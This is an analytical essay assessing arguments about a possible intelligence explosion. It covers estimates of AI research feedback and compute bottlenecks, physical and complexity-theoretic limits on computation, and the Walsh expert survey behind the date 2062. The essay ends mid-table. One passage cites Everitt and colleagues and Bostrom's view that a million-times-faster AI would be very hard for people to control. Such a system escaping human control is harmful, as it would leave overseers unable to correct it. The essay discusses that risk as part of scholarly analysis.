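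Taking the central estimates at face value, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would reach ten times today's about a year and a half after full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The simplest model gives 82% for the same r of about 1.4, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles the speed of progress. In the averages used by Chan and colleagues, such a doubling makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because economists usually expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. With the simpler assumption, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years, so the conclusion does not change much. The assumption that computing power will not hold up the research matters far more.

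### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A growing workforce could make rapid progress with the computers it has if better planning can replace some of the experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computer time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, chose between computing and labour from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. A company that can easily replace labour with computing will respond by buying much more computing per employee. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads to 2% more computing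 per employee. Computing and labour can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu used two models to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, and got opposite results from the same 27 observations. Their basic model, which counts the total computing power available for research, gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other model, which counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest AI systems, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

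The two models disagree because AI systems grew faster than computing became cheaper. The price of a unit of computing fell steeply, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if it could replace labour. But the price of one experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, which suggests that the experiments were necessary.

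The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio was constant, a wrong value would do no harm, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong. The ratio may have been far from one third in 2024, when experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs only 10%, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

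Ho and Whitfill calculated the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. Adding researchers then always helps, but only labour's share of the effort responds to automation. With computing at about two thirds of the total, r falls to a third of its estimated value, which lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the feedback dies out.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They accept that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether they must. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve the method.

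Software progress could also accelerate greatly before a shortage of computing power limited it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, at which computing and labour limit each other. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress would then speed up at most about thirtyfold, but at that pace, what now takes a year would take about twelve days.

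### Data, stubborn tasks and waiting time

Chan and colleagues discuss three more obstacles, for which the evidence is thinner. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming by letting models learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check the answers. This approach suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less well, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

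Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress, since people would still do them at the old pace. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an intelligence explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

Training runs are the main source of waiting time. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either method can save.

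Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, which would produce a temporary spurt. For instance, if a program already uses the hardware at 50% efficiency, improving that efficiency can at most double its speed. They also think AI might become very good at research that raises benchmark scores but remain weaker at making major breakthroughs. Progress could then accelerate in mathematics and software while other fields lagged.

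### How far AI is from the threshold

Chan and colleagues rely on a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues when they write that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The calculation concerns "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. This happens if better software makes AI capable enough to add the research effort needed to find the next improvement at least as quickly.

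They measure capability with Epoch AI's general index. On that scale, a 1% improvement in software efficiency corresponds to about 0.065 points. If r = 1, those 0.065 points must bring at least 1% more research effort, so a full point must bring about 15% more.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model did not make engineers more productive, and for the later one they use the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

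Even 9% is probably too high, because it rests on the staff's own estimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is about 4% per point. But the 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that r is 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would put it between 13% and 8%. If the threshold were 8%, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. In a note on the research, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, because later models have helped researchers much more than early ones.

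An acceleration might be hard to notice when it begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which further research gets harder, which gives a ratio similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones, but this may happen too slowly at first to distinguish from ordinary progress. Heavy spending can also produce rapid progress even when the ratio is below 1. Several companies that learn from one another may exceed the threshold together when none of them does so alone.

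In Burtsev's model, the amplification can later stop. Suppose that capability runs from 0 to a limit of 1 for a given approach to AI, that difficulty rises at a rate of 2/(1 − x) at capability x, and that the strength of the feedback stays at 5. The ratio of feedback strength to this rate starts at 2.5, drops to 1.25 halfway to the limit, and falls below 1 once x passes 0.6. Progress therefore accelerates at first and then meets diminishing returns, unless someone finds a new approach with a higher limit. Walsh's opponents could then be right about the early stage and Walsh about the later one.

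### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad argues against a claim much like the one Walsh disputes, that AI will undergo a sustained period of accelerating growth and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the same kind of curve, hyperbolic growth, to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations forecast in 2019 that the total would level off at about 11 billion.

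Besides diminishing research productivity, Thorstad points to bottlenecks, physical constraints, and poor returns on hardware improvements. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible. Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. On this evidence, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing resources grew faster than exponentially.

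The comparison depends on how one measures performance, as Walsh's quibble about scales suggests. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Steady gains in points are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chess programs gained 43 points a year up to 2006, which multiplied their odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.28 every year. This reply does not work for weather forecasts, whose accuracy is not measured on such a scale.

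Thorstad anticipates the objection and invites critics to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR has since provided a candidate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to Chan and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Whether task length measures intelligence is debatable, but it is closely related to the ability to do research.

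Linear gains may also be enough for an acceleration. The capability index that Cunningham and colleagues use fits Thorstad's description, since each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. Their threshold requires each point to add enough research effort, even if the index itself does not grow exponentially, and the result would be the same on any other capability scale. The models based on r avoid the issue differently, by using the number of AI researchers instead of how intelligent each one is.

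Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom holds up better. Bostrom's model divides the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, and its prediction of an explosion depends on the difficulty staying low. As Harris explains in *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom supported this assumption by claiming that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months. If that were true, adding AI researchers would turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. But the effort had been growing, so the record does not show that difficulty was low.

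Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously impede progress a short way beyond current knowledge. They matter most for growth through many orders of magnitude, since even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many cycles. Chan and colleagues use a less demanding definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. In their calculation, the pace increases tenfold after software efficiency has doubled eight or nine times, a gain of roughly 360-fold. Progress could accelerate that much and then slow long before reaching the level of intelligence that Thorstad considers implausible.

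## Limits from physics and the theory of computation

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits on intelligence, one from the laws of physics and the other from the theory of computation. He treats the computational limit as a possible case of the physical one.

The distance to these limits matters because a distant limit would only end runaway growth in intelligence after it had happened. Walsh is neutral on the distance, seeing no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit and little reason to think that the limit is far away. For some of the limits, the distance can be calculated.

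### Energy and speed

Walsh gives three examples of physical limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, and nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. He does not explain how these would limit a machine's intelligence. Physicists have worked out other limits that apply more directly to computation.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the cell loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>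 joules.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second at Landauer's minimum. By a common rough estimate, the connections in the brain pass on up to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second, so each signal uses about seven million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. One signal may be equivalent to many bit erasures, which would narrow the gap, but the brain is probably still far from the limit.

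Computer chips are even further from Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts. Each calculation uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a single bit. Even if each calculation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps that erase almost nothing, though nobody has built a practical machine that does this.

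In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derives a much higher ceiling from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant. Quantum mechanics allows a physical system with energy E to move from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which allows 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) quotes this figure for Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that could store about 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

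Lloyd's ultimate laptop would be unusable in practice, because all of its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy, equivalent to about 21 megatons of TNT. He nevertheless warns against dismissing physical limits as unattainable, because small quantum computers had already reached some of them under narrow conditions. The ultimate laptop is about 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> times as fast as the H100. Even if engineers only ever close a tiny fraction of that gap, the laws of physics allow computers far faster than both brains and present chips.

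These limits apply to raw computation, and no formula gives the amount of intelligence that a given number of operations can produce. A real machine would also run into problems with cost, cooling and manufacturing long before it came near either limit.

### A mind a million times faster

Everitt and colleagues answer the limits argument by citing Bostrom's claim that an AI may think up to a million times faster than a human. At that speed, it could do about 2,700 years of human mental work in a day, and they conclude that people would find it very hard to control.

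The figure is plausible for signalling speed. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light travels about 2.5 million times as fast. The brain is therefore nowhere near the speed of light, which is Walsh's first example of a limit.

Energy is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second are enough to match a brain, although estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more in both directions. Running that mind a million times faster on chips as efficient as the H100 would take 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. At the brain's efficiency, it would take 20 megawatts. The chips would also have to divide the work without spending most of their time waiting for data from one another, which is difficult when each thought depends on the one before.

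Bostrom's claim shows that the limit on speed is far above human level, but it does not establish how high the limit on the quality of thought is, since speed alone does not produce better thinking.

Yampolskiy replies more generally that the limits may be so far away that no machine reaches them in practice. Observers would then see what looked like an intelligence explosion, and the limits would make no difference to them. The figures above support this for the physical limits on computation.

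He also suggests that physical constants may change over time, and that a machine's intelligence might grow more slowly than the limits move. This reply is weak, because physicists have looked for drift in the constants by comparing atomic clocks and have found none, with a precision better than one part in 10<sup>16</sup> a year. A small drift would hardly help anyway. In Lloyd's formula, the number of operations rises with the square of the speed of light, so doubling that number would require a 41% increase in the speed of light. A change in the constants might also reduce computing capacity. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* notes that a higher speed of light would raise capacity, but a larger gravitational constant would lower it.

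Yampolskiy adds an analogy with the expanding universe. Distant regions recede from each other faster than light, so a traveller moving at the highest possible speed would never reach an edge. But a physical limit, the speed of light, keeps the traveller from arriving, so the example illustrates Walsh's point at least as well as Yampolskiy's.

### Dunbar's number

Intelligence may also have limits that nobody can calculate from the laws of physics, because they emerge only in complex systems. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, a limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain, which he puts at between 100 and 250. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Extending the trend to humans gave a group size of about 150.

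The estimate has not held up well. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the analysis with several data sets and with methods that account for the resemblance between related species. One method gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. They concluded that a cognitive limit on human groups cannot be derived in this way. Dunbar has defended the number by pointing to real communities and social networks of about that size.

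Even if Dunbar's number is right, it is a poor model for a limit on machine intelligence. It comes from a correlation in which the limit on group size rises with brain size, and engineers can enlarge a computer much more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull. It also concerns only one ability. People use writing, law and hierarchy to run companies and states with millions of members, cooperating with others they will never meet.

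Walsh could still be right that intelligence has emergent limits. For example, a large population of cooperating AIs might run into coordination problems that no one has foreseen. But he names no such limit on intelligence itself, and so gives no reason to expect one near the human level.

### Limits on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more specific argument, directed at Bostrom in particular. Becoming more intelligent partly means getting better at prediction. Benthall argues that if a machine cannot improve its predictions much by modifying itself, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion.

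Benthall models the machine as a reasoner that follows Bayes's rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D). The probability the machine assigns to a hypothesis H after seeing data D depends on its probability beforehand (the prior) and on how well the hypothesis predicted the data. This leaves four things to improve.

| What the machine could improve | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It cannot be better than perfect |
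| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| The prior | By definition, it contains only what the machine did not learn from data |
| The data | No fixed limit, but the machine has to get them from the world |

A coin-toss example shows why data matter so much. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time, and ten tosses produce six heads. Even a perfect reasoner's confidence that the coin is biased would rise only from 50% to 55%. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds favour bias by more than 500 million to one, and even a mediocre statistician could tell that the coin is biased. Benthall concludes that a machine would need better data and faster hardware more than better algorithms.

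This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could work out everything by thinking, but three of its four limits are weaker than they seem. The limit of perfect accuracy only constrains a machine that is nearly perfect, and exact Bayesian calculation is so slow for complicated models that practical systems use rough approximations. Hardware limits the number of steps per second, but a better algorithm may need far fewer steps. A system's prior can come from what an earlier system learned from data, which is how language models now approach most new tasks.

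Data are a more serious constraint in fields such as medicine, where even a machine would need ten years to observe how a drug affects people over ten years. In AI research, where experiments run on computers, Benthall's argument depends on whether computing power will limit the pace of research.

Benthall also examines Bostrom's model, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals effort divided by difficulty. If effort rises linearly with intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty also rises linearly, intelligence ends up increasing by a roughly constant amount each year. Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", although the subtitle presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom's argument. Benthall's caution is fair, because the result depends on an assumption about difficulty that the paper doesn't test.

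### Problems that no program can solve

The theory of computation sets mathematically exact limits. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose a program, Halt, always answered this question correctly. One could then easily write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if Halt's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When Contrary receives its own text, Halt's answer is therefore wrong either way, so no program like Halt can exist. The proof doesn't depend on how fast the programs run, which is why Walsh can say that no growth in performance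 will make undecidable problems decidable.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, for almost any question about what a program computes, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. A machine trying to improve itself therefore cannot have a procedure that determines, for every possible successor, whether the successor would give better answers. But it does not need one. Programmers face the same restriction and manage by writing programs they can understand, proving facts about particular programs, and testing the rest. A machine could do the same, though tests can miss faults.

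Yampolskiy replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is correct. Nobody knows how people could solve undecidable problems either, so these limits give humans no advantage over machines.

Performance on some tasks has a limit because a machine can solve them completely. Yampolskiy gives the example of draughts in the 2015 paper that he compares with Walsh's. Once a program plays draughts perfectly, it cannot improve further. This kind of limit is specific to the task, so it would matter for an intelligence explosion only if AI research also had one that early systems could reach.

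### Problems that take too long

Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. A program that tries every setting of n on–off switches needs up to 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so one extra switch doubles the work. A program that tries every order of visiting n cities needs n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) steps, which grows faster than 2<sup>n</sup>. The table shows the largest n that each of three machines could handle in a day with these programs and with a method that needs only n<sup>3</sup> steps.

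| Steps needed | 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second | A million times faster | Lloyd's ultimate laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| n<sup>3</sup> | 4.4 million | 440 million | 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 66 | 86 | 184 |
| n! | 21 | 25 | 44 |

A millionfold speed-up lets the machine handle only 20 more switches or four more cities. Walsh says that even exponential growth in performance is not enough to overcome problems like these. If computers doubled in speed every year, a 2<sup>n</sup> search could handle one more switch each year. In an n! search, each extra city would take longer to add than the last, and going from 1,000 cities to 1,001 would take about ten years.

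Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since the beginning of time. Trying every combination of 400 on/off switches would take more than twice that number. The limit for exhaustive search is therefore not very far above the number of switches that today's computers can already handle.

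But the table describes methods, and a better method may exist. The P versus NP problem is about whether one does. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. A fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, and such methods exist if P = NP.

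The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote the post. Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Fortnow agrees but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. After a week of AI breakthroughs, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof now felt close.

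Knowing whether P equals NP would settle less about AI than one might expect. Computational Complexity explains that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the cases people care about.

### Worst cases and approximations

A problem is hard in the sense above if every method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or artificial. Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) for problems that are intractable in the worst case.

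The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, shows how much heuristics can achieve. The fastest known method with a guaranteed running time for every input takes roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n cities. For 85,900 cities, that number has 25,859 digits, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. For a map of 1.9 million places around the world, the best known tour is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, so a superhuman machine could improve on it by at most that much.

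Walsh answers that heuristics also have limits, and that a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems even approximately. The evidence for this became much stronger in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than one standard technique already gives. The release also included direct proofs of the conjecture's main consequences.

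One of these problems is Max-Cut, which is like dividing staff into two teams so that as many pairs of people who quarrel as possible are separated. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm that always achieves, on average, at least about 0.878 of the best possible result. If the best division separates 1,000 quarrelling pairs, theirs separates at least about 878 on average. Researchers had previously proved only that guaranteeing more than about 0.941 is NP-hard, so a better fast algorithm remained possible. The new result closes this gap by showing that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee 0.88, whether a person or a machine designs it.

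Max-Cut is the clearest example in favour of Walsh's argument, because people reached the limit of 0.878 in 1995, 31 years before anyone knew it was the limit. But the limit applies only to guarantees that cover every possible input. Programs often do much better than 0.878 on the networks that turn up in practice, and a more intelligent designer might still find better heuristics for those networks.

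### Limits that moved in 2026

Walsh's argument assumes that people can tell which problems are hard. AI systems tested that assumption repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, and some of the supposed limits turned out to be wrong.

One concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, the fastest known method had needed about n log n steps for n measurements. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's October release improved on n log n for both the Fourier transform and multiplying whole numbers. At first, the exponent on the logarithm fell only from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Aaronson says that in November it fell to about one half for the Fourier transform.

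A more surprising result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, can all be true at once. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, states that every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of an internal Claude model, reached the same conclusion and showed how to count the solutions.

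In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n) instead of like n, where n is the number of variables. This change is smaller than it looks because logarithms grow slowly. Increasing the number of variables from a million to 10<sup>100</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, only about halves the exponent per variable. Computational Complexity adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

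These results still count against Yampolskiy's remark in a 2015 paper that, for problems that remain only approximately solvable, any improvement would come from additional hardware and not from higher intelligence. The new 3-SAT algorithm solves its problem exactly, but it shows that insight can reduce the computation needed for an NP-hard problem too, though in this case only very slightly.

In November AI systems also proved that some limits on computation are real. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row and column in every possible way, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding the products. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed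 grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson had lowered an estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the 3-SAT result, and raised it to 96% after these proofs.

The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI settled how fast matrices can be multiplied. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying them is most of the work in training and running neural networks. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) traces how the best exponent fell to 2.37117 in August and to 2.25 in October. A proof then showed that 2.25 is optimal for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations.

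For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs about 10<sup>12</sup> steps and the optimal exponent corresponds to about 10<sup>9</sup>. A thousandfold saving would be valuable, but these formulas omit constant factors, which are often so large that the theoretically best method is useless at any practical size. The proof sets a firm limit on one source of progress in AI software, but researchers can still design networks that need fewer multiplications.

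### Quantum computers and hypercomputation

Walsh limits his complexity argument to machines that obey traditional models of computation. Yampolskiy takes this as an admission that other kinds of machine would avoid the problem, and mentions quantum computers and hypercomputation. But Walsh says only that the limits are likely to apply unless machines go beyond those models, and there is little sign that quantum computers would escape the limits.

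A quantum computer does not try all the answers at once, a common misconception that Aaronson warns against under the title of his blog. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches 2<sup>n</sup> possibilities in about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, and other researchers soon proved that no quantum method can do better when the problem has no structure to exploit. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, the machine that handles 66 switches in a day would handle about 132. That is a larger gain than a millionfold speed-up would give, but the work still grows exponentially.

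Quantum computers can solve a few structured problems, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, but nobody has shown that they can solve NP-hard problems quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes a further restriction, which an AI proved in November. It rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data, although most experts had not expected such speed-ups to exist. Quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems, such as the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, if slowly, and so could solve any problem they can.

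Hypercomputers are machines that compute what no Turing machine can, so by definition they would get round undecidability. Proposals typically require infinitely many steps in a finite time or infinitely precise measurements. Lloyd's limits allow a finite amount of matter only finitely many steps and bits, so a hypercomputer would probably need undiscovered physics. Yampolskiy acknowledges that some of these machines are "perhaps not yet discovered". His earlier reply, that superintelligence does not require solving the impossible, is much stronger and needs no new kind of machine.

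### Whether hard problems hold back self-improvement

Every limit in the theory of computation applies to people as well as machines, and a machine needs only to do better than people to be superhuman. Whether a mathematical statement has a proof is undecidable in general, and finding a proof of a given length is NP-hard, yet in 2026 AI systems found proofs that people had failed to find for decades. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of their own amid rumours of the AI result. Aaronson wrote that the last week of November was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity, and hoped it would stay confined to hard mathematics.

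Walsh can accept all of this, because he expects superhuman AI and disputes only runaway growth in its intelligence. His argument would hold if improving AI were like a 2<sup>n</sup> search, with each advance adding one to n and so doubling the work. Machines that doubled in power every year would then make one advance a year. This steady progress would be runaway growth only if the advances kept getting larger.

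AI research does not seem to require optimal solutions to hard computational problems. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-hard in the worst case. Yet developers now train networks with billions of connections by adjusting them in many small steps. This method is not guaranteed to find the best possible network, but it finds good ones, and a self-improving machine needs only a successor better than itself. Diminishing returns could still stop its improvement well below any fundamental limit, but worst-case theorems cannot be used to predict how soon that would happen.

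## Surveys of AI experts

Walsh's 2016 paper contains no survey, only his remark that he and "many of my colleagues" expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. He ran a survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017 for a study of how automation affects jobs, and reported the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). One question in that survey produced the date in the title of *2062*.

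### The 2017 survey

Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, who were conference authors or fellows of a professional society. For comparison, he surveyed 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. These readers reached the survey through a link at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players.

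In the first seven questions, respondents said whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. A small group of researchers in Oxford had labelled the same 70 for a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk. That estimate depended heavily on the labels, so Walsh wanted a larger group to check them.

The last question was when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Walsh defined HLMI as a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

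| | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 31.1 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

Both groups of experts expected HLMI decades later than the readers did, and they considered fewer occupations at risk. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the widest disagreements. For example, 39% of readers and 12% of experts thought economists were at risk, compared with 30% and 6% for civil engineers. Across all the groups, people who expected HLMI later tended to consider fewer occupations at risk.

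The year in the title, 2062, lies between the two expert medians and is also their average when weighted by group size. Respondents could not choose 2062 itself, because the options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh estimated the medians by linear interpolation, so the year in the title depends on interpolating across the 25-year gap between 2050 and 2075. For example, if 39% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 64% chose 2075 or earlier, the median would fall 11/25 of the way between those dates, at 2061.

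The experts' 90% dates are even less exact. Both are after 2100, the last year offered as an option, and Walsh does not say what year he assigned to "after 2100". The answers show only that fewer than half of the experts chose 2100 or earlier.

According to the blurb of *2062*, leading experts predict machines as intelligent as us by that year. It omits that the date marks a 50% chance, and that the experts were asked about machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The typical expert was also more cautious than Walsh had been in 2016, when he expected superhuman AI, a harder milestone, between 2046 and 2056. His remark about "many" colleagues could still be true, since "many" can be less than half.

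Walsh concluded that technological barriers may give society more time to prepare than the public fears. However, the readers do not represent the public well. They chose to take part, and had just read about a victory for AI and about Frey and Osborne's report. The site's audience is also unusually well educated, with 85% holding a degree. The number of readers is uncertain too, because Walsh reports 548 responses but gives a sample of 473 for the occupations. AI Impacts could not explain the difference. Some readers may have stopped partway through the list, but then fewer than 548 probably reached the final question, about HLMI.

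Walsh gives no response rate for the experts, so nobody can tell how much those who replied differed from those who did not. He called the survey the largest of its kind, but this is true only if the readers are counted along with the experts, because a 2016 survey had reached 352 machine-learning researchers.

### The polls Walsh wanted to improve on

Walsh took the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI.

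| Group (replies) | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Far beyond humans 2 years later | Far beyond humans 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
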